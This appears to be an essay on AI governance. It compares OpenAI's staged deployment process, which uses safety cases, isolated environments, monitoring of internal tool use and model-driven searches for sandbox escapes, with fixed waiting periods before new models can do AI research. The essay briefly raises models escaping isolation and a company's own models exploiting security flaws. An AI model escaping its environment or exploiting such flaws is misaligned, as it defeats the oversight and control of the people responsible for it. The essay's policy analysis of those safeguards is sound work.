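OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a more regular procedure. The company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model starts in research, where OpenAI keeps it in an isolated environment without live internet access. Staff may then use it for practical work, and outsiders get access last. Each move to a new stage requires a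 safety review. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environment.

The review before internal use covers a stage that release rules miss. Unlike a fixed waiting period, its length can depend on what the company finds. A harmless model could pass in three days, and a worrying one might never pass. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself, with possible review by its own safety advisers and oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. A company under pressure to keep up with its rivals could convince itself that weak evidence is enough, while a fixed waiting period would apply however the company judged the evidence.

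annawang notes that a waiting period could end either after a number of days or when the developer meets a condition. A law could require both. For example, no new model could do AI research for at least 14 days, or after that until an outside evaluator had accepted the safety case. The minimum would protect the evaluator from being rushed, and the condition would deal with a model that was still dangerous on day 15.

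A long wait would be hard to enforce today because nobody has agreed on what counts as AI research or who should inspect the records. Starting with a wait of 10 or 14 days would let auditors and companies test the filings, access controls and exceptions while mistakes would still do little harm. Companies also need to use the time. Anthropic says that postponing its next training run let it move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It hasn't said how serious those issues were, but attackers or the company's own models might have exploited some of them if training had started on schedule.
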